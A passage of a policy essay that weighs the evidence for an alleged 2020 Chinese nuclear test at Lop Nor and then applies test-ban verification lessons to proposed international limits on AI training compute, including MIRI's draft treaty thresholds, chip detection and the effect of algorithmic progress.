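The CTBTO's approximate coordinates fit badly with SWP's explanation that a cavity collapsed beneath the test site. The two points are almost 60 kilometres apart, whereas a cavity would collapse in one place. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, places both points more than 100 kilometres from the site. Neither location is reliable, though. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specializes in monitoring nuclear tests, found usable signals at only one station and could not determine the position. The coordinates therefore neither support nor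 rule out a collapse.

NORSAR's analysts found some support for the American claim. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they usually are in an explosion. But an earthquake can produce the same pattern when recorded from only one direction. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces, which would be much better evidence.

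In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. However, a cavity finished by March would have left nothing new to see, and China could have tested elsewhere on the site.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, reprocessed the international network's recordings for 21 to 23 June. His method compares the data with the recorded waves of an earlier event nearby, and can detect signals roughly ten times weaker than the usual method can. He found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day and in areas with past tremors or industrial blasting. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test, and analysts have not reviewed them by hand.

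The method works best when the earlier event was close to the new one, sometimes within a few kilometres. Kitov's comparison events apparently date from 2003 or later, after China's last declared test in 1996, so he might have missed an explosion in a seismically quiet part of the site. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, who thought that recordings of known nuclear tests could help the network detect new underground explosions of a few tons or less. A search based on China's old tests would be more informative than Kitov's.

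According to UNITED24 Media, the *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. If the agencies do believe this, they may have unpublished evidence that outside seismologists lack.

### How large could it have been?

The table uses the magnitude–yield formula to convert magnitude 2.75 to a rough yield, with three sets of constants from the National Research Council's study. The first set is for Kazakhstan, the study's nearest test site to Lop Nor, and the second is for Nevada. Both use a slope of 0.75, which fits larger explosions. The third uses a slope of 1, which matches the council's figures for small explosions (200 tons at magnitude 3.8 and 20 tons at 2.8). The other columns multiply the result by a decoupling factor. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long,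 tunnel-like cavities, Liang quotes 20 to 40 for cavities in rock, and the Sterling test in salt reached about 70.

| Constants | No cavity | Tunnel-like cavity | Cavity in rock | Best case, in salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4.45, *b* = 0.75 | 5 tons | 27–54 tons | 110–220 tons | 380 tons |
| *a* = 4.05, *b* = 0.75 | 18 tons | 90–180 tons | 370–740 tons | 1,300 tons |
| *a* = 4.45, *b* = 1 | 20 tons | 100–200 tons | 400–800 tons | 1,400 tons |

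Published estimates fall within or near these ranges. NORSAR estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tons if the explosion was not in a cavity, and its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that a cavity might hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons.

SWP then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield estimate assumes that the explosion took place in a cavity, and the main reason to assume a cavity is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, the signal matches 5 to 20 tons of chemical explosive.

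The choice of decoupling factor also depends on the ground. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang points out that China conducted its past tests there in granite and other rock. A cavity in hard rock would also be difficult to build. Kitov suggests a radius of about 20 metres for a kiloton. If the volume is proportional to yield, a 300-ton test would need a radius of about 13 metres and the excavation of some 10,000 cubic metres. A country with an active test site could do this, but the work would take months, in view of American satellites.

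### Judging the event by the two standards

The treaty fails a standard of near-perfect verification because a forbidden explosion of several hundred tons could have produced this signal, and nobody outside the governments concerned can prove whether one did. The same is true of many small tremors in western China, so the treaty would fail this standard even if China had never broken it.

In 1963 the Chiefs proposed permitting tests that monitors could not detect, and Rodgers and Bermudez have more recently suggested a version of this. If the United States is determined to test, they suggest, the major nuclear powers could agree to allow very small tests, "perhaps below a 500-ton threshold", under open monitoring. The CTBTO says it can identify tests above 500 tons.

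Their proposal, unlike the Chiefs', requires open monitoring. The 1988 experiment showed that rivals can measure each other's explosions on site, and a 500-ton limit monitored with instruments at the test site might be easier to enforce than a total ban monitored from a distance. But the limit would legalize tests that an experienced country can use to develop small battlefield weapons, and would make it harder to ask other countries to give up all testing. Rodgers and Bermudez concede that their idea might weaken the prohibition, and they prefer it only to unrestrained secret testing.

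Under the "adequate" and "effective" standards, the first question is whether the event could matter militarily. If it was a 10-ton explosion without a cavity, it could have helped check that a warhead won't go off in an accident, or tested a simple fission design. If it was several hundred tons, it could have helped develop better fission weapons and compact ones for the battlefield. SWP thinks such weapons could give China more options in a war over Taiwan.

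One test of either size would be unlikely to shift the balance between China and the United States. SWP puts China's arsenal at 600 warheads, up from 300 a few years ago, and mentions a projection of 1,500 by 2035. This growth is a much larger change than anyone could expect from one small explosion, and it doesn't require new tests if the added warheads are copies of old designs.

A series of hidden tests could matter more than a single one. China has conducted only 45 known tests, so its designers may learn more from each new test than American designers would from a similar one. Ten or twenty hidden tests could give China a battlefield warhead that it might not trust without them. Secretary of State Baker's 1992 version of the standard, which requires monitors to find patterns of small violations, addresses this concern better than Nitze's version. By Baker's standard, the alleged series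 matters more than the June 2020 tremor, but the public evidence for a series is even weaker.

More than five and a half years passed between the alleged test and DiNanno's speech. If American analysts needed that long to reach their conclusion, monitoring was too slow for a response that would itself take years. If they reached it sooner and officials chose to wait, the delay was political. The 2019 report on suspected activity in 2018 suggests that the United States can at least form a suspicion within about a year.

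If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and requested an on-site inspection. The inspection would have needed 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member Executive Council. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across in any direction, so one inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's points. The Chiefs had raised the same difficulty in 1963. If the Americans had trusted their own intelligence more than the CTBTO's coordinates, they could have drawn the area around the Lop Nor tunnels instead.

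Osugi also mentions that China might voluntarily announce chemical explosions above 300 tons in advance. Such notices could be relevant even to a signal equivalent to 5 to 20 tons, because mines usually fire their blasts in stages, and a 300-ton mining blast could therefore resemble a single explosion of 3 to 10 tons. Advance notice could help explain some innocent events, though it would not help with an earthquake or with a country that wanted to lie.

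### Whether to test in return

On 30 October 2025, more than three months before the public accusation, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the question. According to SWP, Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly played down the announcement. Russia took the announcement seriously enough that its defense minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed preparing the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya.

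DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before accusing China, so the charge looked to Beijing like preparation for American tests. Osugi considers the connection unclear. The charge could still matter, because a clause in the American testing moratorium lets the United States resume testing if another country tests, and a disputed tremor of magnitude 2.75 could serve as the legal ground.

According to SWP, the United States would need 6 to 10 months to prepare a basic test with few instruments, 24 to 36 months to prepare a fully instrumented one, and up to five years to prepare tests for a new weapon. The basic test would mostly be a political signal.

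Resuming tests would also be an odd punishment. Iklé had complained that returning to the situation before a treaty only leaves the injured country even with the cheater, but here it might leave the United States behind. SWP, Rodgers and Bermudez, and the experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) all expect other countries to follow an American test and learn more from their own tests than the United States would from its. Supporters of testing answer that American warheads contain aging plutonium and that the laboratories' computer models still depend on Cold War data. SWP replies that no current problem urgently requires an underground explosion.

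This weakens the threat behind the treaty. If China's designers would welcome a general return to testing, they have little to fear from an American withdrawal. China's leaders may disagree, because Russia and the United States would be testing too, and India might follow. A punishment that hurt China without helping its laboratories would be more credible, but the test ban does not provide one.

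SWP wrote that by August 2026 it was still unclear whether the United States would test again. The United States had continued experiments that use small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. SWP counts 34 of these since 1992 and reports plans for three a year by the end of the decade. The chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September imitated the kind of test that the United States accuses China of conducting, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

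Experiments like these have also become part of the dispute, because it is hard to say where a nuclear test begins. The United States counts any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small, as a nuclear test. Liang says all the parties to the negotiations shared this understanding, while Rodgers and Bermudez stress that the treaty contains no agreed definition. They recommend that the five established nuclear powers negotiate one and visit each other's test sites. The Biden administration had invited the other four to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

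Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks.

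## How a limit on AI training compute would be drawn and checked

The test-ban debate had a convenient unit, the kiloton. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so people who want an international limit on AI mostly propose to count *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

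### Why compute

A modern AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers run data through the model and correct the numbers slightly each time it makes an error. They do this on specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data, so a reasonable working figure is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the maximum. The total is then

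training compute = number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which the company released in 2025. A cluster of 145,000 H100 chips would need 100 days to do that much computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so the run would draw about 145 MW continuously.

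The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, according to *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Software is much harder to control because anyone can copy it.

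Developers can calculate a model's training compute before they build it. A limit on what models can do would be more direct, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after building it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that compute roughly tracks both capability and cost, and that outsiders can check it by monitoring chips.

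Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, however. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the unit in which the great powers limited their warships in 1922. Its argument is about the number of parameters in a model, which is a poor guide to capability. Compute is a better guide, but a given amount produces more capable models as developers find more efficient methods. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and thinks recent data show a faster fall. At the slower rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would match one that needs about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A fixed limit would therefore permit more capable models every year unless governments also restricted research into better methods.

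### Reporting thresholds and proposed bans

Two laws already use compute thresholds, but neither sets a maximum. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

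These laws mostly trust developers to report their own compute. That may work for a company with a known address and a reputation to protect, but rival governments would want to check each other's figures.

No international agreement limits training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for such an agreement. Four of them set numerical limits: the MIRI draft and the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

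| Proposal | License or monitoring above | Ban above | Grok 4 compared with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 times the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Half the limit |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Half the limit |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Two of the proposals would have allowed Grok 4 with a license, while the other two would have banned it along with many earlier models. Miotti and Aguirre would also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP a second respectively, roughly the maximum speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cap on speed gives other countries more time to notice a forbidden run.

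### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Experts disagree widely about this, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt. The United States and China would lead the agreement and hold a veto over its technical body.

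The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

A separate ban covers using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot take those models back, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop large improvements to them.

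The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose the figure partly because it expects training methods to be more efficient by the time an agreement takes effect. It admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and calls its thresholds a gamble.

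Before a monitored run, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's medium-sized training runs. During the run, the agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model. *Article IV*, a variant published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a run go ahead if the international authority did not answer within 30 days, although the authority could extend the deadline. The variant would be easier on researchers, but an overworked authority might let runs go ahead without examining them.

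The draft would also give governments 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt nearly all private owners, but MIRI compares the limit to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep using registered chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

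MIRI's May 2026 summary and the July 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues both repeat these numbers. Scher and colleagues still saw no political will for such an agreement when they published that version. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the United States and China, which would have to lead the agreement, as moving further apart.

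### What 16 chips could do

The owner of 16 H100s would not have to register them. The table shows how long such a cluster would need to reach each threshold. The second column uses the working figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100, and that they run at half their maximum speed.

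| Training compute | At 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip | On Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training) | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

A training run on one unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored range within weeks. The owner would have to report the run, but inspectors could not use a register to find the cluster. The main ban is much better protected, since few people would run the same chips for two to five years to train a model that was already behind the leading ones when they started. MIRI calls a two-year run "unprecedentedly long" and thinks someone might detect it.

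The limit on further training of existing models is the weakest of the three. An unregistered cluster could reach it in a few months, starting from a model someone else had already trained at great expense. Developers can also split a run across several sites, so a limit on the size of one cluster does not strictly limit the run's total compute.

### Finding the chips

A faster training run needs more chips, so an outside government is more likely to notice it. The next table assumes that a developer wants to finish a run in 100 days at a single site. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' judgment that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are relatively easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

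| Training compute | H100s needed | Power | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Uncertain or difficult |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Uncertain |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Relatively easy |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 145 MW | Easy |

Large data centers are visible in satellite images, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. They still conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

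If negotiators followed the Joint Chiefs' rule of 1963 and banned only the runs they could detect, the limit would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on 10,000 chips running for 100 days. MIRI's ban sets the limit 35 times lower. Whether the runs it might miss would matter is a separate question. Scher and colleagues considered registering chips in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, then those above 10,000 over the next 30. They compare this to the 1963 treaty's omission of underground tests. The drawback is that states would have more time to hide the chips registered later.

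Electricity records could help inspectors find data centers, which use a lot of power at a steady rate. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors would have to visit sites to tell them apart. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 100 visits a week, inspectors could see all of the larger ones in about three months, but visiting 30,000 would take almost six years.

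Below that size, an inventory is more useful than a search. Governments could require owners to declare their chips and compare the declarations with the sales records of manufacturers and dealers. No international register of this kind exists, but Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the sites of only 15 percent, although it had looked only for large facilities. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China this way, and even the lower number is enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

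Inspectors could track new chips more easily, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a registered site. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

### Checking what known chips do

A registered data center could still run forbidden training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely separate ways to check for this, and find that the ones that rely on people are closest to ready.

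| Check | What it would do | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip computes | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still need development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did | The same, plus trusted computers to repeat part of the work |
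| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations safely | Could start soon; success depends on how loyal the staff are to the project |
| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions | Has precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | Exists; hard to show to third parties |

The operator would declare every job its chips have done. Inspectors would repeat a random sample of these jobs on a computer both sides trust and check that the results match. They would then use power meter readings to estimate the chips' total work and see whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

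The accounts would have to be very accurate. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ operations at the working rate. If inspectors can explain 99 percent of them, the unexplained 1 percent is 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run at MIRI's limit. At a site with 1,000 chips, 1 percent would be 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins. Inspectors would also have clues besides the accounts. Training in 2025 needed much more communication between chips than running a finished model did, so slower network connections could make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run.

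MIRI's draft relies on inspectors with regular physical access until the technical checks improve, and requires operators to switch off any chips that cannot be verified. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected secure features for new chips to take another two to five years, and had seen no significant progress since an earlier estimate in 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten described the methods as still unfinished in July 2026. They think inspectors, cameras, sensors and a power switch would together be enough at a known site, because switching everything off is always possible. Their argument is technically convincing, but a government might refuse to shut down a data center that its economy or army depended on. It might also refuse to let a rival's inspectors near valuable models, because careless verification could expose secrets, as Baker and colleagues warn.

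Baker and colleagues designed their six checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and do not claim that they would work for a few dozen chips in an office building. MIRI writes that its 16-chip limit "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects governments to know about large clusters but perhaps not small secret ones. It suggests that inspectors at the large sites look for unfamiliar training methods, because a secret group that had discovered one would need a large cluster to make full use of it.

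For small clusters, the MIRI draft depends mostly on each government to search its own territory, and on whistleblowers to reveal a government that does not. A country that suspected another of a violation could request a short-notice inspection. The 1996 test-ban treaty would require 30 votes out of 51 to approve such an inspection. The MIRI draft requires the approval of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus and at first has two members, the United States and China. Unless the detailed procedures make an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own data centers.

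## Whether small undetected AI training runs could be tolerated

MIRI's draft agreement would regulate training runs that other governments might never notice, such as a few weeks of training on 16 unregistered chips. Supporters of a comprehensive test ban faced a similar problem in 1963 and argued that undetected tests could not change the military balance. The same argument works for AI as long as any run a country can hide is too small to be dangerous.

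### How much margin there was

With the training methods of 2025, there seemed to be some margin between the largest run a country could hide and the runs at the frontier. If the largest site a country could hide has between 1,000 and 10,000 H100s, as estimates by Scher and colleagues suggest, its largest hidden run of 100 days would use between 3.5 × 10²⁴ and 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 took 14 to 140 times as much compute. The runs that advance the frontier are also the easiest to detect.

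When MIRI explained its thresholds, it believed that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that mattered for its agreement. It deliberately set the ban well below them because nobody knows how far above them the danger begins. A developer who secretly exceeded the limit tenfold would therefore use up part of the safety margin but probably not cause a catastrophe. The Joint Chiefs' 1963 rule left no such margin because it set the legal limit exactly at the detection threshold.

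Many hidden runs would not exceed the ban's compute limit. Under the draft, a developer may do 5 × 10²² FLOP of training with the inspectors' approval. Doing the same run in secret breaks the reporting rule. The secrecy matters most when it hides a new method, because a run that uses familiar methods produces a model that inspectors would probably have allowed.

How much undetected training a government can tolerate also depends on what it wants from the agreement. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might object to any model better than the existing ones. Someone who only wants to prevent superintelligence can accept larger undetected runs.

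The margin may already have shrunk. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warned in August that companies' models "could soon be catastrophically dangerous". Barnett helped write the MIRI draft, so he is not a neutral judge. But if he is right, a cheater no longer has to go far beyond the frontier to do serious harm.

### Better methods shrink the margin

A kiloton is the same amount of energy every year, but the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Suppose it falls by a factor of *r* each year. A 10²² run will then match what once took 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times as much, after

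log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years.

The table applies this formula to five published estimates of *r*. The last two columns use the same method to show when smaller runs would match Grok 4, counting from its release in July 2025.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | 10²² matches an earlier 10²⁴ run | 10²⁴ matches Grok 4 | 10²² matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
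| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 16 times | MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), median | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

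Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only *pre-training*, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. It drew a trend line for each of several capability levels and got a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how it combined the lines. It expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

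These ranges are wide because there is little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and they can tune a model to do well on the tests used to measure capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared individual models directly and found yearly factors from 2 to 400. Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The highest estimate, 60 times a year, can be tested soon, because it implies that by early 2027 someone should be able to match Grok 4 with about 290 H100s and 100 days of training.

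Small runs may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from training larger models, because a few important innovations save more compute at larger scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind current language models, saved a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments imply a yearly factor of only 2.23 at 10²³ FLOP, and at that rate a 100-fold margin would last nearly six years. An agreement that stopped training runs from growing might therefore also slow the algorithmic progress that threatens it.

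But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five powers of ten. The experiments also don't account for gains from better data, which Epoch AI considers an important source of progress. One way to get better data is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the compute. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing large models, so a secret developer could train a small model on their outputs.

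The table shows how fast small runs catch up with existing models, but catching up does little harm if everyone is already allowed to use those models. The danger begins when a small run produces a better model than those. Nobody has measured how quickly that would happen if large runs stopped.

Better training methods also make cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the size of the clusters that inspectors have to watch falls just as fast. At that rate, a job that needs 16 chips would need only one after two and a half years. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 10 each year, this would take 14 months. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

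Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A 100-fold margin would cover two such jumps but not three. A secret discovery might also come with little warning.

### What the cheater gets

A nuclear test gives designers measurements, which they need years to turn into weapons. A training run gives the cheater a working model.

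According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all, so a government that exposes a secret run can punish the cheater but cannot be sure of taking the model away.

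Still, a few hidden chips can run only a few copies of a large model. Some models become more capable when they do more computation on each problem, and if dangerous uses need a lot of computation, the cheater would have to use large clusters that inspectors already watch. A hidden model is therefore less useful than an openly deployed one, unless it can do serious damage from a small cluster or help find better training methods.

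Small runs can also serve research, as small nuclear tests did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists the need for compute to test ideas as one fact that matters for enforcing limits on research, but the amount needed can be tiny. At the working rate used earlier, one H100 does 10¹⁸ FLOP, the largest scale in the transformer experiments, in about 42 minutes. Sixteen chips could do 20 runs of 10²² FLOP in a year, close to the number of small tests the Soviet Union conducted in late 1962, which was 26. The runs would produce no seismic waves for monitors to detect.

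However, small experiments may not reveal what works at large scale. If the most valuable innovations save more compute in larger runs, a secret laboratory could misjudge their value or would need a larger run to confirm it. Nuclear designers had the same problem with small tests, but in AI a method that makes large runs unnecessary would remove it.

### If one missed run is too many

The Foster–Brown study could accept a loss in tactical weapons because the Soviet Union would gain only a relative advantage. Supporters of the MIRI draft fear an absolute loss, in which one superintelligent model threatens everyone, including the country that built it. A small chance of that outcome could outweigh many undetected training runs that do no harm.

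Taken alone, this argument would require near-perfect verification, which no treaty can achieve. Governments would have to compare the risk under an imperfect agreement with the risk without one. Suppose that countries under an agreement hide ten small runs a year, each with one chance in 100,000 of producing a catastrophic model. Without an agreement, companies openly conduct 50 large runs a year, each with one chance in 1,000 of producing one. The yearly risk is 0.01 percent with the agreement and about 5 percent without it. Even if the hidden runs were a hundred times as dangerous as assumed, the agreement would still be safer.

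Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the example shows only that an agreement that misses some runs shouldn't be rejected just because an absolute loss is possible. That possibility is a reason to set a low limit and to keep checking whether small runs have become dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

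### Deterrence and the time to respond

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely detection must be to deter a secret AI program. In his model, two countries have paused development, and the leader is six months ahead. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep the pause. A country that secretly advances scores 3.2 if it escapes timely detection, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts its own program. If *s* is the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay when

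1.0 × *s* + 3.2 × (1 − *s*) < 2.5.

This requires *s* to be above 32 percent, close to the 30 percent that Krass thought might deter a test ban violator. The scores are illustrative, and Gan says some of the values behind them are not based on evidence.

A 32 percent chance of detection might deter a calculating government, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If a single success could be catastrophic, the two countries might want to reduce the chance of success to 5 percent. In Gan's model, this would take almost eight times as much monitoring, more than four times what either country would be willing to pay for. Countries that fear an absolute loss therefore need enough monitoring to prevent cheating rather than just deter it, which may cost more than they will accept.

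The time to respond also shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months. Cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan's cheater is a whole national program, so these figures do not apply to 16 chips in an office building. A small run can finish within weeks, so inspectors who came once a year would usually arrive after it had ended.

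The punishment in Gan's example is a return to racing, so a version of Iklé's objection applies. A government's threat to resume racing is less credible the more dangerous it believes the race to be. The example gives a resumed race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 60 percent and everything else stayed the same, the injured country would score 0.4 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

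Barnett is more optimistic about enforcement. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be willing to enforce the rules against others, using force in extreme cases. That is plausible for a large secret program, but it is harder to believe that one nuclear power would attack another over a few hundred chips.

### Slowing research and lowering the limit

Supporters of an agreement can reply that its terms need not stay fixed. The MIRI draft lets the parties change the thresholds, and it also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI. In monitored runs, inspectors would probably allow only methods from an approved list, so using a new technique would be evidence of a violation.

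Lowering the limit on training compute keeps a given capability out of reach for a while. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of ten each year, the limit would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years. The ban would then cover runs on unregistered clusters that nobody could reliably find.

Slowing research helps more than improving detection. If training methods improve tenfold a year, a 100-fold margin between the largest run that could escape detection and the smallest dangerous run lasts two years. If restrictions cut the improvement to threefold a year, the margin lasts 4.2 years, and if they cut it to 1.5-fold, more than 11 years. Learning to find sites a tenth as large adds only one year if methods keep improving tenfold a year.

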